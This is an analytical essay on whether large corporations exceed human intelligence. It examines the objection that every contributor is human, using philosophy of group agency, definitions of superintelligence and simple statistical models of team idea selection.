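# Do large corporations exceed human intelligence? Billion-line codebases, litigation capacity and the objection that every part is human

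## The claim and what "exceeding human intelligence" can mean

A large corporation is a single legal entity that directs the work of thousands of people, much of it mental, such as designing products, writing software and preparing lawsuits. The results are often more than one person could produce. No engineer could alone write a codebase of about two billion lines, the size usually given for Google's, and no lawyer could alone review the millions of documents that a big company's legal defence may involve. Some writers conclude that corporations are already more intelligent than human beings. Others reply that everyone in the corporation works at an ordinary human level, and that only the amount of work is superhuman.

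The idea has had advocates for more than a decade. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) described corporations as intelligent agents that share the planet with individual humans. Philosophers dispute whether corporations are agents at all, and even if they are intelligent agents, they are not necessarily more intelligent than people. Hillis (2019) went further in *Emergences*, a talk to fellow scientists, saying that corporations and nation states are much more powerful than individuals in some dimensions and much weaker in others. For example, a corporation that lobbies Congress can follow the details of bills as no individual can. The economist Glen Weyl made the boldest claim in a November 2025 talk, which Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports. He said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions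 and cultures. The argument from codebases and legal research has no named author, though Hillis's remark about Congress is similar to the legal part.

### The argument and the component objection

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Writing a vast codebase, or preparing a vast lawsuit, is cognitive work.
2. No individual human could do it.
3. Corporations do it.
4. Whatever does cognitive work that no individual human could do exceeds human intelligence.
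5. So corporations exceed human intelligence.

Premise 4 is easy to leave out, but it contains nearly everything contentious in the argument. It is false as stated. Forty schoolchildren doing long division by hand will finish more sums in an hour than any mathematician could, but nobody would call the class more intelligent. A defender has to narrow the premise to work that an individual cannot do for some reason other than a lack of time. A giant codebase may qualify, because no single programmer has mastered every specialty that goes into it. But that is a claim about range of skill, and it needs its own defence, which the line count does not provide.

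According to the component objection, a corporation is not more intelligent than humans because each of its contributors works only at a human level. This argument, too, depends on a premise that is easy to miss, namely that combining human-level work can only add to its quantity and never raise its level. The objector must also take "more intelligent" to refer to level rather than quantity or range.

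Even if both parties agree on who wrote each line of code, they disagree about whom to measure the corporation against and on what dimension.

### Compared with whom?

The claim is easy to defend if the comparison is with a median person, since a corporation can hire people well above the median at whatever it needs. It is harder to defend if the comparison is with the best individual. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play the board game Go in 2010. The company could find the strongest player on its staff and play about as well as that employee, who would easily beat an average player but lose to the world champion. But Boeing's best design for a passenger aircraft is probably far superior to anything one Boeing engineer could produce alone.

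If the comparator is a lone person, a great many things pass the test. In the discussion after Hillis's talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that a community of foragers may already be a superintelligence compared with one of its members. Weyl's list of examples shows that he accepts this kind of consequence. Anyone who thinks *large corporations* are special needs a more demanding comparator than a person working alone.

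The lone person is also something of an abstraction. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm, hunt or gather to survive. He relied on textbooks and food that other people produced. If the individual in the comparison keeps these benefits of society, it is hard to see why they should not keep a computer as well.

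Tools matter to this comparison because corporations have so many of them. Hillis calls corporations hybrids of technology and people. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines an organisation to include its machines. A fair test would then compare the corporation with an individual who has modern tools, and by that test premise 2 has begun to look dated. Genewein and colleagues report that AI recently translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Two billion lines is four thousand times as much, and a translator starts from a finished design. But until recently a half-million-line project would have gone to a team, so the claim that no individual could do it depends on the tools available at the time.

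The remaining comparison is with a group. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a study of how researchers define human-level AI, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares machines both with one human and with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. No corporation could exceed all humanity, because its staff are part of humanity and whatever they achieve together is already included in what humanity can do. The study adds that humanity's collective intelligence may be impossible to measure. A more useful comparison here would be with the same number of equally able people who are not organised as a company. If the corporation outperformed them, that would show that the organisation contributes something beyond headcount.

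### More of what?

"More intelligent" can refer to volume (how much mental work gets done), breadth (how many kinds of skill go into it), speed, or quality. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a vocabulary that covers most of this ground. He distinguishes three forms:

- Speed superintelligence is an intellect that does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence is a system of many lesser intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any present system.
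- Quality superintelligence is an intellect at least as fast as a human mind and far better in the quality of its thought.

A collective gains volume and breadth most easily. But Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes every existing corporation, whatever it can do, because the definition requires a system to far exceed all present systems, and an existing corporation is one of them. A corporation today can have collective intelligence, the capacity of a group to solve problems by combining its members' work.

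The benefit of combining people's work depends on the task. A parallel task can be split into parts that different workers do at the same time. When ballots are counted after an election, for example, each counter can take a pile and the totals can be added at the end, so more counters will finish sooner. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the one before it. On a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, nobody can start on the seventh clue until someone has found the sixth, no matter how many people are hunting.

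Speed can mean throughput, the amount of work finished in a given time, or latency, the time a single item takes from start to finish. A baker who goes from one oven to ten can bake ten times as many loaves a day, but each loaf still takes forty minutes. Similarly, hiring more workers raises a corporation's throughput but doesn't reduce its latency, and can increase it if each item now has to pass between desks. This is why Arbital denies that corporations have any basic speed advantage over the people in them, since speed "does not parallelize".

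That is right about a single train of thought, but the answer changes with what counts as an item. A thousand programmers will deliver a whole operating system much sooner than one programmer would, so if the operating system is the item, latency falls. It stops falling once the only work left is a sequence of steps that can't be divided among people. A corporation can therefore be far quicker than any person at a large project but slower than most people at answering a letter.

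The introductory site AISafety.info uses Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence and concludes that corporations are superintelligent "only in a limited sense". They come closest to the collective form. They can do cognitive work far beyond any one human, such as designing every part of a smartphone, as long as it breaks down into many parallel, human-sized pieces. They lack speed superintelligence, because no number of people will program an operating system in one minute. They also lack quality superintelligence, because ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded.

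The thought experiment about physicists compares a group of *average* physicists with one of the best who ever lived. But a corporation can hire the best. If it employed Einstein, it could presumably get general relativity from him, as the company in Arbital's example gets good Go from its strongest player. So the thought experiment supports a narrower claim than it first seems to, that having more people does not make up for lacking a genius. It does not settle whether an organisation can think *better* than its best member.

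A reader's comment under AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* distinguishes minds that merely run side by side from minds whose work is organised. The commenter sees no reason why a clever enough organisation of human-level minds could not emulate a greater mind, with gains in depth or even speed. A gain in depth is a real possibility, and claiming it means denying the objector's premise that combining minds only adds quantity. A gain in speed is much less plausible, since the people emulating the greater mind would have to pass its every thought between them by talking or writing. The comment gives no example of either.

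### Success across many tasks

This leaves open how many tasks a corporation must be good at to exceed human intelligence. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic, which is cognitive work, but it can do nothing else, so it is not more intelligent than its owner. Yet it would qualify as more intelligent under premise 4 of the argument.

The usual remedy is to define intelligence as success across many tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in a definition of 2007 that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, took intelligence to measure "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave it a mathematical form:

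Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment together with a goal to pursue in it, and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments carry more weight. Nobody can calculate the score of a person or a company, because K cannot be computed, but the formula is useful for stating what one would be measuring.

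An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to corporations. Take ten tasks of equal weight, each scored from 0 to 1. The calculator gets 1 for arithmetic and 0 for everything else, an average of 0.1. A person who scores 0.5 on each task averages 0.5. Now suppose a corporation scores 0.9 on the five tasks that divide well and gives each of the other five to a single employee, who scores 0.5. Its average is 0.7. On this kind of measure, a corporation can exceed a person even if it is no better at half the tasks. The weakest assumption is that the corporation does as well as the employee it gives the task to. Arbital judges, without offering data, that corporations are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

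A stricter standard requires superiority at everything. The LessWrong post quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, who wrote that an organisation would be strange if it were better than the best human, or even the median one, at everything humans do, from composing music to proving theorems. The post replies that only skills relevant to an entity's own goals should count, and an oil company doesn't need to compose music. But this rule readmits narrow systems like the calculator. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, needs no skill except Go, so it would lack nothing relevant. The reply is stronger for corporations because their goals require more skills. To make money from oil, a company needs geology, engineering, law, finance and some understanding of politicians, which is a wide range, though not the full human one.

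Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would not expect more facts to settle which tasks belong on the list. In their view, "intelligent", like "healthy", both describes and commends, so choosing the tasks is partly a judgement about which abilities are worth having.

### DeepMind's yardstick

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, which gives organisations two roles that are easy to confuse. When the report discusses ways that many AI systems might combine, it compares this to human intelligence aggregating into "superintelligent social and organizational entities". It observes that a modern research institution can take on problems that would defeat any single polymath. That sounds like an endorsement of the claim about corporations.

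Yet Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparison with organisations. Their artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI has to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks, so they exclude AlphaGo and other systems that excel in a single domain. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology so that the experts can't win by building an ASI first.

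Genewein and colleagues liken the size of this imaginary group to that of an entire research field or a large corporation. A real corporation could hardly meet this standard, because the group is an idealised corporation, better coordinated and staffed only by experts. But this is no evidence that corporations fail to exceed *individuals*. Genewein and colleagues explain that they set the standard so high to avoid having to draw a precise line between individuals and collectives, and the polymath whom the research institution outdoes is still one person. They also allow that a system that reached only expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. A very large and diversified company might come near that description, at least on work that does not have to be quick.

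The report discusses machines, but it leans against the objection that a whole made of human-level parts cannot exceed human intelligence. It imagines millions or billions of human-level AI systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and finds it hard to argue that this would fall short of ASI "even though each individual AGI system may be at human level". However, this example changes both the number of components and their speed, while a corporation can change only the number.

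## Conceptual arguments about wholes and parts

A corporation can add people but cannot make them think faster, and everyone it adds is another ordinary human. Whether it therefore thinks only at a human level depends on whether the component objection is about its people or their work. In the objection's weak form, everyone at Boeing works at a human level, so Boeing does too. In its strong form, each step in Boeing's output is one that some human could take and understand, so no single idea in that output can be better than a human idea.

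### The weak form: human-level parts, human-level whole

The weak form commits the fallacy of composition by assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts. Brains show that a whole can be more intelligent than its parts. A neuron either passes on a signal or doesn't, depending on the signals that reach it. No neuron can add two numbers or understand a joke, but a brain made of neurons can do both.

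Some inferences from parts to wholes are good. If every tile on a floor is blue, the floor is blue. But if every tile is square, the floor may still be L-shaped, because its shape depends on how the tiles are arranged. The weak form would work if intelligence were like colour, but brains are strong evidence that it is more like shape.

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, views people as making up a corporation somewhat as cells, tissues and organs make up a person. He likens a power struggle among senior managers to the contest in a brain between signals that excite neurons and those that inhibit them, which ends when one neuron wins and fires.

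This refutes an inference, but it does not show that any corporation is more intelligent than its staff. Most ways of connecting neurons would produce nothing useful. The brain also shows that intelligence can appear in a whole whose parts have none, whereas employees are already intelligent, and whether joining them together produces more intelligence is a separate question. The connections between employees are also much poorer than those between neurons. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote Arbital's entry on corporations, observes that people have to communicate across verbal barriers, and that some problems may require "one BIG brain" with high internal bandwidth. Two engineers in a meeting exchange a few words a second, far less information than passes between the two halves of either engineer's brain.

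### The strong form: human-level steps

In the strong form of the objection, the objector breaks a company's finished product into steps and identifies a person behind each one. The objector doesn't infer anything about the company from facts about its people. If people do all of the company's thinking, it is hard to deny that a person is behind each step, but this doesn't establish that the company is no more intelligent than a human.

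Different people may understand different steps. Every component of an airliner can have an engineer who understands it, even if no engineer understands every component. The strong form establishes only that someone understands each step, so it is compatible with a design that no human could hold in mind as a whole, which is what impresses people about large corporations.

The objection also depends on what counts as a step. A patient student can check every inference in a mathematical proof that they could not have found. If understandable steps were enough to make work ordinary, no mathematician would ever have surpassed that student, and a vastly superhuman machine's proof would count as ordinary as long as the machine wrote it out in full. The objector therefore needs "step" to mean something larger than an inference, such as the idea of which direction to try next.

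Understood this way, the strong form identifies a real limit. A company cannot adopt a plan that nobody in it could think of, and it will rarely adopt one that nobody in charge can recognise as good. Yudkowsky similarly denies that corporations are, in general, "cognitively uncontainable", which roughly means having options that a human mind cannot take in. He allows an exception where a company's researchers know something about their field that outsiders don't, but the outsiders could follow the plan if somebody gave them the missing information.

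The game of Go illustrates what lies beyond the limit. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake but that turned out to be excellent. A company of human players who chose their moves by discussion would probably have rejected that move even if someone had suggested it.

The limit is looser where a company can try things out. A drug company can test thousands of compounds and sell one that works, even if nobody predicted which one would work or knows yet why it does. So the limit applies mainly to decisions that a company has to judge beforehand because it gets only one attempt and can't easily undo the result, such as whether to merge with a rival.

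The strong form therefore proves only that each of a corporation's ideas is no better than the best its people can think of and recognise, or stumble on by experiment. It does not limit how many such ideas a corporation can combine, or show that a design containing a hundred thousand human-sized ideas is itself human-sized.

### Is there one thing to call intelligent?

The comparison with brains assumes that a corporation is a single whole. A brain belongs to one person, but "Google" might be just a convenient name for many people and the buildings they work in.

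Kuipers thinks that a corporation is an agent in its own right. He uses the definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which an agent is anything that can be regarded as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. A corporation has goals, makes plans and spends resources on them. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases, reports and memos, but most is in the heads and skills of its staff. It also draws inferences. Some follow fixed business procedures, while others begin with one person's decision, which the appropriate colleagues check against the company's goals and values before anyone acts on it.

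Corporations clearly qualify as agents by this standard, but so does a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches on the boiler. The standard is easy to meet, and meeting it implies very little about how intelligent an agent is.

Kuipers argues that a large corporation is a distinct agent from even its most powerful member. In 1985 Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs. Kuipers reasons that this would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He accepts that the distinction is a matter of degree, and that a tiny corporation's agency can't be distinguished from that of its founders.

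Jobs's dismissal proves that Apple was not Jobs, but not that Apple was anything more than the managers and directors who dismissed him. A band can fire its singer without the band being an extra musician. Kuipers concedes that the dismissal could be seen as office politics among "very human" managers, but replies that the same politics is also the corporation's mechanism for making decisions. That may be true, but if both descriptions fit everything that happened, the dismissal gives us no reason to prefer one over the other.

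Kuipers says that individuals are far better than corporations at innovative design, and that a corporation as such has no imagination, by which he means the ability to envisage something that does not yet exist. His example of an individual with this ability is Steve Jobs. On his account, Apple was able to dismiss Jobs because it was an agent in its own right, but it had relied on him for something it could not do itself.

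### Groups that hold views their members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed a more careful theory. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states representing how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings in light of both. A group agent is a group organised so that the group itself can meet these conditions. List's examples include firms, courts and states. Pedestrians on a street do not qualify, nor do workers on strike, since a strike is something that individuals do together.

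List believes that group agents exist because social scientists need them to explain behaviour. Economists use the same models of rational choice to explain the actions of firms and individuals, and a profit-maximising firm may fit those models better than any human being. He argues that if we can't explain how something behaves without treating it as an agent, we are provisionally justified in thinking it is one, much as physicists are in believing in electromagnetic fields.

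The argument depends on whether the idea of a group agent is indispensable or merely convenient. Saying that Microsoft wants higher profits saves time, but perhaps a patient economist could say the same thing by listing what its managers and shareholders want. Showing that the idea is indispensable requires a case in which this translation into individuals' attitudes fails. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, takes one from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

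Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. Each judge reasons flawlessly from his or her own view of the two issues, and they vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
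| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three judges find that there was a valid contract, and two find a breach. By law, those findings together make the defendant liable, yet two of the judges find the defendant not liable. Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another because different pairs of judges find the contract and the breach, and only Judge C finds both.

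The defendant wins if the court counts votes on the conclusion, but loses if it counts votes on each premise and derives the verdict from the results. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who named this conflict the doctrinal paradox, note that the two procedures agree in most cases. Counting the possible answers supports this. Each judge can answer the two questions in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations for three judges. The paradox requires one judge to answer as A does, one as B does and one as C does, and there are only six ways to assign those roles. In the other 58 combinations, both procedures give the same verdict.

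Pettit argues that the problem extends far beyond courts. In one of his examples, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay would be bearable. Suppose one of three employees doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the measure would work, and the third can't afford the loss. Each question still gets a two-to-one majority in favour, so a chairperson who takes a vote on each question will conclude that the company should make the sacrifice, even though all three employees think it should not.

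The same trouble can build up over time. A company's directors might vote in January to take on no more debt and in March to leave the dividend alone. In June a majority might want to buy a competitor, which the company can afford only by borrowing or cutting the dividend. If the directors follow the majority on all three questions, their policy will be incoherent. To keep it coherent, they must overrule the majority on one of them, either by giving up the purchase or by reversing an earlier vote. Pettit calls this choice the discursive dilemma. A group can't be certain of both reflecting what its members think on every question and keeping its own views consistent.

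Philip Pettit thinks that groups with a purpose tend to put consistency first, and that this gives them minds of their own. If he is right, a company can hold a view that none of its members holds. That would be a counterexample, with people as the parts, to the weak form of the component objection.

But the company's view is not necessarily better. If all three employees are right that the sacrifice is a bad idea, the company has reached a wrong conclusion that none of them holds. Any of the three can also follow the reasoning from the majority votes to that conclusion, so it is not beyond human understanding. The discursive dilemma therefore does not refute the strong form of the objection.

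### The individualist reply

Individualists hold that talk of what a group does or thinks is shorthand for what individuals do and think. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces the view to a philosopher named Lewis, who argued soon after the Second World War that only individuals act and answer for their actions. Fourie considers Velasquez's version the strongest sustained one. Velasquez argues that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation merely carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. He holds that individuals have intentions in the full sense because each has a conscious mind to hold them, while a corporation has only "as if" intentions.

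*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, a working paper that defends individualism, uses an idea from the philosopher Kirk Ludwig to describe the three judges. Each member of a voting group has a conditional intention to support a result if the agreed procedure produces it. Judge C thinks the defendant is liable but also intends to go along with whatever the vote decides. On this view, anyone who knows the votes, the procedure and these conditional intentions can work out what the court will do, and the court has no attitude of its own.

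Pettit's side can answer that a group's behaviour is as hard to work out from its members as a person's behaviour is from neurons. That seems a fair point against the argument from derivability. If a court is not an agent because its verdict can be derived from its judges, then a judge whose verdict could be derived from neurons would not be an agent either. An individualist who still wants to count the judge as an agent needs some further difference between people and groups. Velasquez offers consciousness, which may well be a difference but has no obvious connection with how well something solves problems.

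*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* also tests this empirically on 14 US Supreme Court decisions. In each, most justices agreed on a ground for the result but split over why that ground was correct, so each deeper reason had only minority support. Later judges should give the deeper reasons as much authority as the ground that rests on them if they treat the Court as a single rational agent, but less if they just count justices. An AI model, GPT-5, classified later citations as positive, negative or neutral. The majority's ground fared better than the main deeper reason in nine decisions, worse in three and the same in two. It fared better than both competing reasons in only seven of the 14, and a joint test of the two comparisons was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.073).

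That is weak evidence for individualism about the Supreme Court, and even weaker evidence for individualism about corporations. The paper reports that whenever the Court has faced such a dilemma, observers have credited it with the judgment that most justices preferred. So the Court counts votes on the conclusion, which is the procedure that lets a group's views become inconsistent. Pettit's claim is about groups that protect the consistency of their views. A board bound by its earlier commitments is a likelier example than a court whose nine members each sign the opinion they agree with.

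The law doesn't settle the question either, although it treats a corporation as a person that can own property and go to court. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, describes three theories of this personhood. Aggregate theorists see it as shorthand for a web of private arrangements among people, fiction theorists see it as a creation of the state, and realists believe that corporations attain some independent reality, with interests of their own. Chesterman finds that realism appeals more to theorists and sociologists than to legislators and judges. He also quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who remarked about a century ago that courts and legislators do their work without agreeing on any such theory.

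Much of the argument about superhuman performance does not require settling whether individualism is true. An individualist can accept that Boeing designs better aircraft than any engineer could design alone, if this means that Boeing's engineers, organised as they are, design better aircraft together than any of them could alone. The individualist will reject only the further step to a single mind, called Boeing, that is cleverer than the engineers. But the individualist version of the claim still needs the words "organised as they are", so denying that there is an extra thinker does not support the component objector's claim that organisation adds only quantity.

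### Superhuman at some tasks, human at the rest

Yudkowsky's position in "Corporations vs. superintelligences" is close to rejecting the weak form of the objection and accepting the strong form. He holds that corporations are superhuman, compared with an individual, at cognitive work that divides well among many people, and that at other work they range from below human level to the level of a very able human. His examples include a company playing Go and a real chess game, Kasparov against "The World", which Kasparov won.

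Yudkowsky argues that corporations inherit most human abilities because they consist of humans. They can reason about any subject, form strategies in the real world, and model other people well enough to deceive them. They inherit human limitations too. A corporation can't improve the basic workings of its employees' brains, and its attempts at something similar tend to slow it down with bureaucracy and internal rules. It also doesn't always act as a unified agent. For example, an executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of personal prosecution.

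This seems broadly right, but Yudkowsky supports it with examples rather than measurements, and his best example, aircraft design, doesn't fit his category very well. The parts of an aircraft depend on one another in a way that ballot counts don't. A heavier engine needs a stronger wing, which adds more weight, which affects how much fuel the aircraft must carry, so engineers can't design the parts separately and combine them at the end. If Boeing is superhuman at this, it is because the company has found ways for thousands of specialists to keep adjusting to one another's work. The important question may then be whether an organisation can feasibly coordinate a task's parts, which it can do for some tasks that are far from neatly parallel.

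Luke Muehlhauser objects that organisations lack human versatility, because none is as good as humans at everything. This objection counts against any claim broader than Yudkowsky's. Muehlhauser adds that organisations have the sorts of limitations that people have because they consist of people, which repeats the objection that every part is human.

The two halves of this argument are in tension. If organisations share their members' limitations because they consist of people, they should share their members' versatility for the same reason. An oil company could commission a symphony if it needed one. Muehlhauser's examples concern what organisations usually do, and a company can have good commercial reasons for never composing anything. However, being able to acquire an ability is different from having it. A company that could hire composers can't yet compose, just as someone who could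 learn Chinese doesn't yet speak it.

Still, hiring is a much quicker way to acquire an ability than learning. A rich corporation could in principle employ an outstanding person in every field. It would then have a wider range of abilities than any human has ever had, even if it was no better in any one field than the person it employed there. Muehlhauser's standard demands more than this if "humans" means the best human at each skill, but the corporation would meet it if "humans" means any one human.

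### Where the corporation ends

The arguments so far treat a corporation as a collection of people. Muehlhauser does so explicitly when he contrasts an organisation's brains, which have to fit inside skulls, with an AI that could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall replies in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* that many organisations already have warehouse-sized data centres. In his view, an organisation includes its machines, so its cognitive power comes from both brains and data centres.

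If Benthall is right to count machines as part of a corporation, the component objection is based on a false premise, because some contributors are not human. Google had owned DeepMind for about two years when AlphaGo played its surprising move in Go, so on his definition a corporation came up with an idea that its human players would probably have rejected. The strong form of the objection therefore fails for such a company. But the victory does little to show that *organisation* produces superhuman intelligence, because the superhuman part was a machine, and an individual who owned it could have played the same move.

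Benthall's definition also makes it hard to say where a corporation ends. He observes that cloud computing leaves a computation with no fixed location, and that many organisations outsource their AI research to others with which they are "intertwined". If a company's abilities include those of its suppliers, then two competitors that rent the same system both contain it, and a corner shop with an internet connection has many of the abilities of large technology companies. Kuipers relies on a legal boundary, the corporate charter. A charter establishes when a corporation exists, but not which thinking belongs to it, and Kuipers himself counts documents and databases as part of a corporation's memory.

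There may be no correct boundary. When comparing corporations with people, it matters more to draw the boundary in the same place for both, so the individual should have modern tools too. The component objection breaks this rule if it lets the individual keep a computer but counts only the company's staff.

### Consciousness

Outperforming every human being would not show that a corporation was conscious. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for years, and few people suppose that the programs feel anything. Kuipers regards corporations as intelligent agents but thinks they are unlikely to be conscious in any meaningful sense, and he concludes that they have no conscience because they can't feel shame or guilt. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. But his argument depends on how the country processes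 information and responds to its surroundings, and would be no weaker if the country were much stupider than its citizens. List (2016), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, approaches group consciousness through integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far the parts of a system form an integrated whole. On that theory, two systems could do equally well at every task even if only one of them was conscious.

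## Mathematical models of what combining people can add

The component objection assumes that combining human-level work can only increase its quantity. Simple mathematical models can test this by calculating what a group of people of ordinary ability would achieve. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses several such models and concludes that corporations are superintelligent in some ways. For simplicity, he assumes that corporations use no AI, so all the thinking in his models comes from people.

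### Specialisation

The simplest way to combine people is to let each do what they are best at. If a(i, j) is person i's ability in field j, and the group always gives a field to its strongest member, then the group's ability in field j is

A(j) = the largest a(i, j) among its members

Miles's example is a rocket, which requires knowledge of engines, aerodynamics, structures and avionics (the onboard electronics). Suppose each of four engineers scores 90 in a different one of these fields and 40 in the other three. Each engineer averages 52.5, but the team scores 90 in every field. The team's engine, however, can be no better than its engine specialist can make it. Miles concludes that specialisation produces intelligence that is superhumanly *broad* but not superhumanly *high*.

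Breadth is worth more than this suggests if a product fails whenever one of its parts fails. If each score is the percentage chance that a part works, and the rocket flies only if all four parts work, an engineer working alone would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. A generalist with a 70% chance in every field would succeed 24% of the time, and the team 66% of the time. The component objector is right that no part of the team's rocket is better than one of its members could make, but wrong to infer that any member could build as good a rocket alone.

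The formula also treats people's abilities as fixed. A company can pay someone to work only on engines for thirty years, and that person may become better at them than a lone rocket builder could. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* adds that members of a group can teach one another, which usually takes less effort than each working everything out alone. The group still can't exceed its best member in a field, but it may have helped that member improve.

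Specialisation works less well when a problem spans several fields. A hospital, one of AI Impacts' examples, can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors can. But if a patient has a rash, a cough and failing kidneys, three specialists may each treat one symptom without anyone noticing that the symptoms share a cause.

### Choosing the best idea

Some tasks don't divide into fields. A company that needs a new strategy, for example, can ask everyone for a complete idea and keep the best one.

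In Miles's model of this, the quality of a person's ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120, and about one in fifteen scores above 130. If n people each contribute one idea, the expected quality of the best is

E(n) = 100 + 20 · m(n), where m(n) = n ∫ x · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here x is an idea's score in standard deviations above the mean, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that an idea scores below x. An idea is the best only if the other n − 1 ideas all score below it, so the formula raises Φ(x) to the power n − 1. It multiplies by n because any of the n people could have had the best idea.

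*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n draws, which is twice m(n) because the bell curve is symmetrical. For larger groups, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates m(n) as (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4. The results from these two sources are below, next to the values Miles reads off his own simulation.

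| People | m(n) | Expected best idea | Miles's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 | 107 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 | 135 |

Miles's figures are too low for the distribution he describes. A standard deviation of 10 would give 106, 125 and 132, so his graph probably shows a narrower distribution than he says. Using the distribution he describes roughly doubles the benefit of a large team. His main conclusion still holds, because returns diminish steeply. With the corrected figures, going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points, and the next nine hundred people add only 15.

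In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives √(2 ln n) as an upper bound for m(n). This bound grows extremely slowly. For ten billion draws, more than one for every person alive, Gwern calculates that m(n) is about 6.45, so the best idea would score 229. Increasing the group from a thousand people to ten billion would only double the gain.

Large groups are also more reliable. The best of a thousand ideas scores below 150 only about once in 500 attempts, whereas a single person reaches 150 only about once in 160. Miles thinks this is enough to call such a team superintelligent, since even its worst efforts are better than almost anything an individual comes up with. But he adds that the team will never have an idea that no human could have. That is true, but only because someone in the team must have had the idea. The model puts no upper limit on scores,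 since a normal distribution gives every score some chance, however small.

One person who had a thousand ideas of the same quality would do as well as a thousand people with one idea each, but would take much longer. In this model, having more ideas makes the best one better, contrary to what the component objection assumes. However, someone whose average idea scored 165 would match the whole team with a single idea. For ten thousand people, the expected best score is about 177. If Einstein's ideas about gravity were better than that on average, ten thousand average physicists would usually lose to him, as in the thought experiment about general relativity.

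The model leaves out improving an idea after choosing it, which is an important way of working. Suppose ten people each suggest a change to a plan, the group adopts the best one, and they repeat this for ten rounds. If the changes average no improvement and their quality has a standard deviation of only 10 points, each round still adds about 15 points, and ten rounds add about 154. That is three times what a hundred people would add by each suggesting a complete plan once. This estimate is too optimistic, because improvements usually get harder to find, but it may be closer to how companies develop products. The process also takes ten rounds instead of one, and each round has to wait for the one before.

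### Correlated ideas and the recognition limit

Miles gives two reasons why even his model overestimates corporations. First, it treats people's ideas as independent, but colleagues who trained at the same universities and read the same reports tend to think of similar things.

A standard way to represent this appears in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026), a paper on the statistics of extremes. Each score has a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to one person. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's scores, the shared part has weight √ρ and the private part has weight √(1 − ρ). Choosing the best idea can't improve the shared part, because it is the same for every idea on the table. The expected best is therefore

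E(n) = 100 + 20 · √(1 − ρ) · m(n)

If people's ideas have a correlation of 0.5, the score of the best of a thousand falls from 165 to 146. Fewer than sixty people with independent ideas would do as well. A company can therefore gain more by hiring a few people who think differently than by hiring hundreds who think like its existing staff.

Miles's other caveat is that somebody has to recognise the best idea, though this is often easier than having it. Writing a program that tells cats from dogs is hard, but anyone can test one by showing it some pictures. Rocket designs are harder to judge. Anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, but finding the fault in the blueprints takes much the same skill as designing a rocket that works.

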